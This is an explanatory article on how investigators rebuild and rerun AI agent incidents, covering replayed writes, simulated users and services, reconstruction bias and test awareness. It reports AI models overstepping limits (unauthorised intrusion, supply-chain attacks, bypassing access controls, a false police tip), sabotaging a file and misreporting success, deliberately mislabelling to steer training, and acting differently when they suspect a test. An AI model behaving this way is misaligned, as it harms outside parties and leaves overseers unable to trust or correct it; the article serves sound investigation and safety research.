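Specialists in crash recovery call the difficulty with writes the output commit problem. A computer can return to a saved state after a crash, but this doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. If a cash machine pays out £100 and its computer then returns to a state from before the payment, the customer still has the money. The standard solution is to delay the output until the system has saved enough information that it will never have to return to a state from before the output. A cash machine would securely record the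 withdrawal before releasing the notes.

This works for crash recovery because the aim is to continue from the latest safe point. An investigator, however, deliberately returns to a point before the output, and saving more information beforehand doesn't help with that. The investigator therefore has to keep the rerun agent's writes away from the real service.

Resampling a single action avoids the problem, since investigators don't carry out the proposed write. If the run has to continue, the agent needs a reply. When the recording has no matching reply, investigators can have a language model imitate the API or send the request to a test account.

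Many vendors offer test accounts. Stripe's, for example, accept made-up card numbers and move no money. A test account runs much of the vendor's real software, so a badly formed request usually gets a realistic error. But the account starts out empty, and records that investigators recreate in it receive new identifiers. If the agent's context mentions customer 4417, the test account will have no customer with that number, so a program between the agent and the account has to translate the old numbers into the new ones.

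In the database incident, an investigator could open a new project with the cloud provider and create two throwaway databases called db-east and db-west, which the agent could delete harmlessly. But if the agent asked for the details of db-east, it would see a tiny database created that morning, with no connections. Those details would be strong evidence of a test database, and the original agent saw nothing like them. Until the agent deletes the database, the investigator should answer this request from the recording, with the original size, creation date and 40 connections. Only the deletion should go to the test project.

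A test account also runs the vendor's current software. For example, a test project at Railway today might offer the 48-hour recovery window that PocketOS didn't get. It helps that some vendors let customers keep using an older version of an API.

### Why services don't recognise a repeated write

The service itself may be able to prevent a rerun from doing the same damage twice. Many payment services let the caller attach a unique identifier to each request. If the service has already processed a request with that identifier, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

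This protects ordinary programs, which can save the identifier and send an identical request. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the protection can fail for agents, because the model writes the request again after a restore. The new request may have the same purpose and amount but a different identifier, in which case the service treats it as a new payment.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated services and an agent that ran the model Qwen3-32B in Claude Code. They placed each checkpoint just before an irreversible action. All 10 runs that returned to the checkpoint made the payment twice, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. This shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but the experiment is small and covers a single model, so it doesn't establish how often they occur in practice. They also collected complaints about repeated or leftover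 effects of tool calls from the users and documentation of 12 agent products, and found that no framework guarantees that a call takes effect exactly once.

Restoring an agent can also let it use an approval twice. If a manager's approval is valid for only one action, the restored agent may still have it in its context with no record of having used it. In the tests, a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected the second attempt, but one that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it.

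A careless rerun can do new harm and confuse the evidence. Each duplicate payment has its own reference, so each looks legitimate in the bank's records. Someone who examines those records later could conclude that the agent paid twice in the original run, when the second payment came from an automatic recovery or from the investigation. To determine where each payment came from, investigators have to compare the bank's records with the agent's log, including the time of every restore.

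Zheng and colleagues propose a program that would log every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. The model would ignore details that normally vary, such as identifiers and timestamps, and compare those that show what the agent intends, such as the recipient and the amount. If the calls mean the same thing, the agent would get the recorded reply. Otherwise, the program would block the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the run.

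They haven't built this program, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes. If it treated "db-east" and "db-west" as a trivial difference in wording, it would return the recorded reply for deleting one database when the agent had tried to delete the other. An investigator would also want to count blocked calls as results, because an agent that chooses a different recipient in the rerun has diverged from the original run in an important way.

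### A false tip that went unnoticed

The longer an incident goes undetected, the fewer of these records remain. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about one of the cases.

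*Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) puts the discovery about two months after the submission. *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police hadn't known about the submission. They then searched the site's tip records and found the message, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

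In this case the service's own record survived, but many organisations automatically delete spam after a few weeks. Without that record, nobody could have confirmed from the police side that the message had arrived or what had happened to it. A provider that kept its logs for only 30 days would also have lost the transcript.

The page itself is harder to recover. The model was working on randomly selected pages, so nobody had a reason to save this one in July. A web archive might have a copy of the form from that summer, but probably not the confirmation page, because archiving programs don't normally submit forms. The wording of both pages matters for judging what the model recognised. If the form included a plain statement that tips go to homicide detectives, it is harder to argue that the model didn't know where its message was going. If that statement appeared only on the confirmation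 page, the model read it after sending the message. The spam label is irrelevant here, since the site applied it after the model had acted.

Rerunning the task on the live site could send the police another false tip. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic has since cut off web access in all its internal tests. This prevents such accidents, but tests that involve the web will now have to rely on recordings and copies, which have gaps.

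An incident can go undiscovered for longer than two months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. Anthropic's first search missed the case because it left out a set of transcripts. The company identified that set in August and found the intrusion by scanning it. Anthropic still had its transcripts from January, but the other organisation may not have kept its server logs that long, since it had no reason to preserve them until it learned of the intrusion.

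## What can stand in for human replies and lost services?

Backups and recordings don't include the people who answered the agent. The colleague's "go ahead" was the last thing the agent read before it deleted db-east, but a rerun agent may ask a different question. Some services can't be restored either, because their owners have closed or rebuilt them. Investigators then need a stand-in, often a language model, to produce the replies that nobody recorded.

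### Reusing the old reply

A recorded reply is valid only if the rerun agent's message gives the person the same information and asks for the same decision as the original. The wording can differ somewhat, because people tolerate rewording better than APIs do. If the rerun agent writes "About to delete db-east for the test clean-up, OK?", only the wording has changed, so the old answer probably still applies.

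Suppose instead that the rerun agent writes: "The wiki lists db-east as the test database, but it has 40 open connections. Do you know if anything live uses it?" A replay program that returns "go ahead" gives the agent an assurance the colleague never gave. If the agent then deletes db-east, the colleague looks responsible for a mistake that happened only in the rerun.

SWE-Together, a system for replaying recorded coding sessions with new agents, has a language model decide when to send each of the user's old messages. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this approach on 89 real sessions. When the new agent acted differently from the original, usually no old message fitted, so the simulated user accepted the work or told the agent to continue. In 96.1% of replays, it did this at least once where the real user had stepped in. An investigator who reran an incident this way would therefore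 have a simulated user who was more permissive than the real one.

### Asking the person again

The real colleague knows things that no log contains, such as whether they had heard about the spring swap or had only glanced at the message on a phone. But they now know that db-east was live. In experiments from 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who learned how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely than those who didn't, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people to recall predictions they had made before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

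The colleague may therefore sincerely say "I would have told it to stop", and has an obvious interest in believing it. Asking about facts is safer than asking what the colleague would have done. For example, investigators can ask whether the colleague saw the announcement of the swap, and then look for the announcement in the chat history.

They could also show the conversation, up to the careful question, to several engineers who haven't heard about the deletion and ask each to reply. Hindsight wouldn't affect these replies, though the engineers may know more or less about db-east than the colleague did. Such engineers would be hard to find after an incident as well known as PocketOS.

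### How closely do simulated people resemble real ones?

A language model standing in for a person can answer any new question immediately, and can do so a thousand times. Researchers have compared these simulated people with real ones mainly in customer service, using the τ-Bench tasks.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The models gave fuller information at the start, cooperated more and complained less. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

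*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks that the agent never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time. On tasks that it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with Americans 39.0% of the time. The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of standard American English (11.7 points).

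In both studies the people were playing a part too. Someone told to return a parcel has no reason to change their mind halfway through. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, whose payment records show who eventually bought. A model read each conversation up to a chosen point and wrote the customer's next message. Its messages closely matched those of customers who went on to buy. For customers who didn't buy, its messages expressed resistance about half as often as the real ones and were nearly twice as likely to sound as if the customer was considering the purchase.

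| Measure | Real people | Simulated people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
| Messages with polite wording | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Agent's success rate | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
| Failures that were the agent's fault | 24.5% | 48.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Resistance, among people who didn't buy | 25.1% | 13.5% | Chen |

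The figures on fault come from only 45 failed conversations of each kind, which the researchers read themselves. With real customers, most failures were the customer's fault, often because customers were ambiguous or only partly followed instructions. An investigator who replaces a vague colleague with a clear, attentive model may remove part of what caused the incident.

Chen's design is the closest to an investigator's problem, because the model continues a real conversation from a fixed point. The result is discouraging, since the reply that matters most after an incident is often a refusal. A stand-in also normally answers every message, while real people sometimes don't reply.

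A reluctant or suspicious reply can change what comes to light. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros to undermine an experiment it objected to. The model reported a routine success and admitted the change only when the simulated project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved files. If the project lead had only thanked the model, the deception would have stayed hidden.

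### Faults that the outcome conceals

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed and tried seven models as the customer on 375 tasks. The choice of customer model changed the agent's average score by up to 15.2 percentage points. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. One said it was turning off its phone's Airplane Mode but never used the tool to do so, so it stayed on.

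The most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked. This made little difference to the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, an effect that an investigator who looked only at outcomes would miss. A central question in the database incident is whether the agent checks before it acts, and a stand-in that opens with "db-east went live in the spring, by the way" removes the need to check. A stand-in that doesn't know about the swap, on the other hand, is likely to approve the deletion too readily.

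Telling the model to be more difficult has had limited success. When Chen told it that it could be uninterested or impatient, it became more resistant in the wrong cases, when playing customers who had gone on to buy. In a small trial, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave one model a prompt based on their findings, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Another approach is to train a model on real conversations so that it can play the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that AI assistants look less capable when tested with such models, and takes this as a sign of realism. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried one and found that it resembled people less than most general-purpose models did. They think agents did worse with it because it followed its role poorly, so a lower success rate alone doesn't show that a stand-in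 is realistic.

Software developers may be easier to imitate than customers. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a language model compared simulated follow-up messages with real ones in 171 replays. The simulated message contained all the real developer's requirements in 59.65% of cases, and the two had nothing substantial in common in 10.53%. Kim and colleagues scored simulated replies on content and style, and their best stand-in reached 53.2 out of 100 for a single reply and 44.9 for three in a row. Sixteen people who read replays of their own sessions marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them and 13% as not like them.

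Most of these comparisons need a real reply, which doesn't exist once the rerun diverges from the original session. Kim and colleagues therefore tested their stand-in indirectly. They replayed each session with one agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and another that avoided them. With a good stand-in, the second agent's session should go better. With theirs, it did 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

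Even a high score on such tests may not mean much. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing their goal or making them favour one agent. Three existing sets of tests each detected only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work. The researchers' own tests detected all ten, but their measures of group behaviour could reliably identify a group that approved broken work only when all of its users did so, not when half did.

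### The colleague's missing answer

Investigators don't have to bet on a single reply. Suppose they rerun the database incident 100 times from just before the message to the colleague. In 70 runs the agent announces the deletion much as before, gets the recorded "go ahead", and deletes db-east in 63 of them. In the other 30 it asks about the 40 connections. The investigators continue each of those 30 runs with three different replies:

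| Reply to the careful question | Deletions in the 30 runs | Deletions in all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| "Go ahead" | 27 | 90 |
| "No idea, ask the platform team" | 6 | 69 |
| "It's live, leave it alone" | 0 | 63 |

If the colleague would have given one of these replies, the deletion rate is between 63% and 90%. That range may be precise enough, and the investigators can report it without claiming to know which reply the colleague would have given.

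The 30 careful questions show that the model can recognise the connections as a warning, whatever the reply, though not that the original agent did. In the six most revealing runs, the agent raised the danger itself, got no reassurance and deleted the database anyway, which ignorance does not explain well. The 27 deletions after "go ahead" are harder to interpret, because the agent could reasonably have taken the reply as an answer to its question.

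### Simulated services

Services follow fixed rules, so in principle they are easier to imitate than people. The hard part is keeping each reply consistent with everything that happened before it.

One approach is to return real responses from a cache and have a language model supply the rest. StableToolBench, a test of how well models use tools, took this approach because many of the public APIs it relied on had stopped working. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, then trained a small model specifically to imitate APIs, using about 95,000 requests and responses from more than 7,000 of them. They measured how far its wording overlapped with real responses, on a scale from 0 to 100:

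| Successful calls | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Trained model, on APIs included in its training | 74–86 |
| Trained model, on new APIs | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o without special training, on new APIs | 13.4 |

Further training on calls from StableToolBench's cache raised the model's score on other calls from that cache from 27.1 to 84.9. A company with a large archive of a lost service's responses could therefore build a fair imitation of the service's style. But the score measures overlap in wording, so a response that gave db-east 4 connections instead of 40 would get almost full marks despite losing the warning.

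*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict the consequences of a tool call. It gave seven models the complete state of a simulated service, the tool's code and the agent's call, and asked for the reply and the resulting changes to the state. When the call changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they were right in only 10–23% of cases overall. Accuracy was 36–72% for a single change and at most 4% for five.

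The test is strict because a single wrong field counts as a failure, even if it is a timestamp that no model could predict. The results are also for models without extended reasoning. More worryingly, among calls with at least three changes where the model got the new state wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50–64% of cases. Neither the agent nor an investigator reading the transcript would notice the error at that point.

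Over a longer run, a simulated service that works only from the conversation can also fail to reflect earlier writes, a problem Liu, Hui and colleagues call state drift. It might confirm that it has deleted db-east and then, three calls later, return the database's size and creation date. An agent that sees the database intact might delete it again, whereas an error might have led it to investigate.

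### Keeping a record of the state

An explicit record of the simulated state reduces these errors. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) allows a fact into the record only if it was there at the start or a tool with permission to make changes created it. The simulated tool must treat the record as the truth and return an error for any transaction that isn't in it. Without this rule, a transaction invented in one reply becomes the basis for the next reply.

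*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at PayPal. After each step, a separate model works out the current state by rereading the whole run, so that one mistake doesn't carry over into every later update. The simulated tools invented information in 1.33% of runs and the simulated users in 0.67%. Both rates rose steadily as the researchers removed facts from the starting description.

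These rates are compatible with the poor results in EnvSimBench because the studies checked for errors differently. Chuang and colleagues had a language model look for invented information, whereas Liu, Hui and colleagues ran the real code and checked every change. A simulated service can lose a write without inventing anything, so the first method can miss that error. An investigator's records are also more like the incomplete descriptions than the complete ones.

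When a service's rules are known, ordinary code keeps track of its state better than a language model does. To simulate the cloud provider in the database incident, a short program could keep one entry for each database and remove the entry for db-east when the agent deletes that database. The language model would then only have to word the replies.

### Building a stand-in from the log

For a service, investigators can combine these methods as follows:

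1. List what was true when the rerun starts, such as the databases, their connections and the agent's permissions, and note where each fact comes from.
2. Give the stand-in the recorded requests and responses from before that point. They show it the right format, and its own replies must not contradict them.
3. If the rerun agent repeats a recorded call while the service is in the same state, return the recorded response.
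4. Otherwise, have the stand-in reply from the list of facts, and update the list after every write.
5. Mark each invented reply in the new transcript, so that anyone can see which results depend on it.

If a missing fact could affect the agent's choice, investigators can try several values for it, as with the colleague's reply. An agent may behave differently if the replies look artificial, which is another reason to prefer recorded ones.

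A stand-in for a person needs that person's motives as well as the facts from the log. Kim and colleagues have a model list what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what prompted the user to raise it. After each of the agent's turns, the stand-in checks which of these conditions now hold and replies in the user's style. For example, if the real user objected to an early commit, the stand-in objects only if the new agent also commits early.

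This keeps the stand-in close to the evidence, but it also means the stand-in ignores anything the user never reacted to in the recording. If the colleague never mentioned connections, the stand-in has no basis for reacting to 40 of them, which is what the careful question is about. The stand-in also reads all of the agent's tool calls and results, while the colleague saw one chat message.

### Keeping later knowledge out

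Kim and colleagues build their list from the whole session, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues base their description of each user on the full conversation and the finished work. Using the whole record makes sense for a benchmark, but the end of an incident's log contains the harm and people's reactions to it.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults, one of which turned a user's dissatisfaction with the original agent into a lasting trait. The simulated user then stayed critical even when a new agent did everything right. Similarly, a description based on the colleague's messages after the deletion would portray someone who distrusts agents and knows which database is live, and who would never have written "go ahead".

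The colleague's stand-in should therefore receive only the date and what the colleague could have seen before the question arrived. It should not receive the agent's reasoning or the incident report. The cloud provider's stand-in, however, may use facts that investigators discovered later, provided they were already true at the time, because the real service would have answered from its actual state.

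If a single model plays both the colleague and the provider, the "colleague" may mention something that only the provider knew. This is a good reason to use separate models, or at least separate contexts. Anthropic's use of a Claude model to simulate tool results also raises the question of what the simulating model can see.

A stand-in model's training data may also include reports of the incident. A model trained on news from after April 2026 may recognise the PocketOS story as soon as a deletion comes up. Investigators can use an older model or change the names, although changing names in the agent's own context would alter the rerun.

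### When another agent replied

Sometimes the "go ahead" comes from another AI agent. If its operator saved its exact context and the same model is still available, investigators can ask it the careful question a hundred times and, unlike a human witness, it will have no memory of the deletion.

However, the second agent may need a restored world of its own. It might look up db-east before answering a question about the 40 connections, and investigators would have to supply a realistic result. It may also belong to another company that kept no logs. Both agents now vary from run to run, so investigators should first hold the second agent's replies fixed wherever they still fit, and resample them only afterwards.

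## How does a faulty reconstruction distort the cause?

Old backups, archived pages and stand-ins leave differences between the rebuilt world and the original. A difference that could change what the agent sees or does is a reconstruction error, and it can lead investigators to the wrong cause even when they run every comparison correctly.

To test a possible cause, investigators compare how often the agent does harm with and without one change. *Why Did My Model Do That* gives a clear example from an invented office, where the model Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced material about surveillance in one file with mundane content. They had written the whole scenario themselves, so there was no original for it to differ from, but a reconstruction of a real incident can differ from the original.

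Suppose investigators want to know whether a clear warning on the wiki page would have prevented the deletion of db-east. Let D(x, w) be the share of runs in which the agent deletes the database under condition x, with w for the original world and w′ for the rebuilt one. The investigators want to know

E = D(no warning, w) − D(warning, w),

but they can only measure

E′ = D(no warning, w′) − D(warning, w′).

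A large effect favours ignorance. A small one, with deletions still common after the warning, favours indifference.

Some errors cancel in the subtraction. If the rebuilt world adds ten percentage points to both rates, E′ equals E. Whether an error cancels can also depend on how investigators express the effect. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing odds, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. Suppose the true deletion rates are 70% without the warning and 20% with it, or odds of 7 to 3 and 1 to 4. An error that multiplies both odds by ten gives rates of about 96% and 71%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to about 25, but the warning divides the odds by about 9.3 in both worlds.

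### Which way does each error push?

Most errors don't cancel on any scale. The direction of the bias depends on the kind of error:

| Error | Likely effect on the reruns | Bias in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the agent saw is missing | More deletions | Towards ignorance |
| A restored page contains later news of the incident | Fewer deletions | Towards indifference, because the original agent looks reckless by comparison |
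| Credentials have expired | Workarounds that never occurred, or runs that stall | Towards indifference if the agent works around the obstacle; towards caution if it gives up |
| The setting looks artificial | More or fewer deletions | Either way |
| An error is larger in one condition than in the other | A difference between the conditions | Either way, even if the factor has no effect |
| Only well-logged incidents can be rerun | None within a single incident | Either way, in conclusions about agents in general |

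Leaving one sentence of the agent's instructions out of a reconstruction can change the conclusion about what caused the incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report that the model tried to plant malicious code in an outside software project in 26 of 50 runs. When they added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it did so in 4 of 49.

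If a real agent had done this with the extra sentence in its instructions, but the sentence was missing from the log, the behaviour would appear in about half the reruns. Investigators would probably blame unclear instructions. But the agent would have broken an explicit rule, which models in its position rarely do. These figures come from the ten scenarios that had most often produced such behaviour in early testing, so a missing sentence may matter less in other scenarios.

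A sentence missing from the record can also conceal a motive. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, models had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. It sometimes openly cited the effect on training in its reasoning. Without that sentence in the prompt, it gave the wrong label in 27.8% of cases, and the reasoning that the researchers inspected mostly relied on loopholes in the labelling rules. An investigator whose record lacked the sentence would therefore find a model that seemed to have misread the rules, when the original model had often known the right answer and given the wrong one.

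Where investigators place a restored warning can also affect the result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran a real incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a software maintainer during a hacking exercise. When they put an explicit instruction not to attack in the summary of the model's earlier work, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. But they point out that such instructions would often appear in the system prompt or the user's message. A model might obey the same words more reliably there, so a rerun with the warning in the wrong place could overstate how readily the agent ignores it.

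Information added after the incident has the opposite effect from a lost warning. Suppose somebody later added this line to the wiki: "db-east is LIVE, an agent deleted it in May". A rerun agent that opens the page will almost certainly stop. Investigators who don't notice the line may conclude that any reasonable agent would have stopped, and that the original agent went ahead despite knowing the danger.

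Information from after an incident can leak through places that investigators may not think to check. Kirgis and colleagues list tests in which coding agents found the future state of a project in its Git log. A project folder restored to its state on the morning of an incident could have the same flaw if its Git history still contained the commit that repaired the damage.

Expired credentials create an obstacle that the original agent never met. In the database incident, the cloud provider accepted the agent's first request. If the token has since expired, the rerun agent gets an error and may search the project for another token, much as the PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file. Investigators would then see an agent bypassing access controls. That tendency may be real and worth fixing, but it played no part in the deletion of db-east. Such obstacles are common even in purpose-built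 tests, where errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks, according to studies that Kirgis and colleagues cite.

An obstacle can also make a dangerous agent look safe. Many of Souly and colleagues' runs ended when the model failed to solve a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, or to get a throwaway email address. They therefore treat their rates of harmful behaviour as lower bounds. In a larger set of simulated exercises, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues read models' reasoning to see why attacks had stopped short. Some models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers. A broken login page in a reconstruction could stop any of these three, and an investigator who looked only at the outcome would mistake the failure for restraint.

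Limits on the rerun can have the same effect. When Lynch and colleagues first gave Claude Opus 4.8 a budget of about 10,000 tokens for each labelling decision, it mislabelled 50.0% of the transcripts. In some of its longest deliberations, it ran out of tokens before reaching a label. With about 32,000 tokens, it mislabelled 74.4%. An investigator who reruns a long task with a smaller budget than the original could similarly miss harmful actions that come late in the task.

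### What if half the reruns look fake?

Return to the warning that truly cuts deletions from 70% to 20%. Suppose that half the reruns contain some detail that makes the setting look fake, and that in those runs the agent deletes the database 90% of the time whether or not it has seen the warning, because it believes that nothing is at stake. Let p be the true rate, f the share of runs that look fake and q the deletion rate in those runs. The measured rate is then

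(1 − f) × p + f × q.

| | True rate | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% | 80% |
| Warning | 20% | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% | 55% |
| Effect of the warning | 50 points | | 25 points |

The measured effect is half the true one. The agent also seems to delete the database more than half the time after a clear warning, so an investigator would probably call it indifferent to the warning, even though in the original world the warning would have stopped it four times out of five. Comparing odds doesn't correct the error, since the warning appears to divide the odds of deletion by about 3.3 instead of 9.3.

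If the agent instead treats the fake-looking runs as a test and never deletes anything in them, the measured rates are 35% and 10%. The effect is again 25 points, because it is multiplied by 1 − f whatever the value of q. But the agent now looks careful, because it deletes the database in only 10% of runs after the warning. The same agent could therefore receive opposite verdicts, depending on what it does when it suspects that the setting isn't real.

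### Effects from nothing

The calculation assumed that the warning doesn't affect how many runs look fake. It easily could, because someone designing a test might plant a conspicuous warning on a wiki page.

Suppose the warning has no real effect, and the agent would delete db-east in 40% of runs with or without it. But adding the warning raises the share of reruns that look fake from 10% to 50%. If the agent never deletes anything in a fake-looking run, the measured deletion rate is 36% without the warning and 20% with it. An investigator would report that the warning prevents nearly half of the deletions and conclude that the original agent acted out of ignorance. The company would then add ineffective warnings to its wiki.

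Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Across the 100 scenarios in AISI's larger set of exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement reflects better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

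Among OpenAI's models the same exercises show the reverse pattern:

| Model | Runs in which its reasoning stated that tool results were fabricated | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Under 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 32% |

GPT-6 Astra may be more willing to attack outsiders, or better at noticing that there are none. The model was right that the tool results were fabricated, but the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Souly and colleagues regard them as a failure to follow instructions whether or not the environment was real.

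A stand-in's reply can also affect one model and not another. In the AISI exercises, any model that asked a question received the same automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In the ten selected scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs and treated the message as permission in 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the message couldn't have misled them in this way. If investigators used a similar message in place of a human colleague's reply, only a model that asked for permission could mistake it for approval.

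When the first reconstruction doesn't reproduce the harm, investigators will naturally adjust details until one does, which can also create a false effect. Suppose they build 20 versions and run each ten times, but the adjustments make no difference and the agent deletes the database 10% of the time in every version. There is a 77% chance that at least one version will show three or more deletions by luck. If the investigators pick that version, add a warning and run it again, the deletion rate will probably fall back towards 10%, and the warning will seem to have worked.

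Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues faced it when they built tests of unauthorised behaviour. Their first versions typically produced none, so they had to adjust the tests until some appeared, but they judged each adjustment across randomly chosen settings and models instead of a single promising combination. An investigator has less freedom, with only one incident to match, but can at least rerun the chosen version unchanged before comparing it with anything.

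### Which incidents get rerun?

Even perfect reruns can mislead people who generalize from them, because only incidents with good records can be rerun. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, ignorance caused 60 and indifference caused 40. Companies with outdated wikis probably keep poor logs as well, so investigators might be able to rerun only 20% of the incidents caused by ignorance, compared with 60% of those caused by indifference. They would then rerun 12 incidents caused by ignorance and 24 caused by indifference, so indifference would account for two-thirds of the rerun incidents but only 40% of all incidents.

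The bias could equally go the other way. An agent that deletes logs to hide its actions removes some of the clearest cases of knowing harm from the sample. Investigators may also leave out models that recognise the reconstruction as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their reruns of the Mythos 5 incident because it did so too often for them to trust the results. The exclusion was sensible, but it limits their conclusions about that incident to models that recognise the simulation less often.

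### Do models behave differently when they suspect a test?

The worked calculation assumed that an agent acts differently in a setting that looks fake. Researchers have tested this in several ways since 2025, with mixed results, partly because an agent can suspect two different things. It may do more harm if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it believes nobody can get hurt, and less if it thinks somebody is judging its conduct.

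The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting way to cheat and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If the difference is real, an investigator who had to substitute the newer model for the older one would introduce a sensitivity to signs of testing that the original agent didn't have.

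*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to voice suspicion of a test. In some scenarios, this made misaligned actions more likely. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* adds that some of the suppressed features represented fake or suspicious content. The experiment is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but suppressing a model's sense that something is suspicious might also make it less careful for reasons unrelated to whether it thinks it is being tested.

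*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises similar work. Models tend to refuse more requests and score better on safety when they mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Changing their internal representation of that suspicion changes how often they comply with harmful requests.

A model's written suspicion that it is being tested may matter less than its internal suspicion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. But it also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which the same kind of edit had at most small effects on the answers of models with public weights. In Lynch and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly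 sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These samples are too small to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

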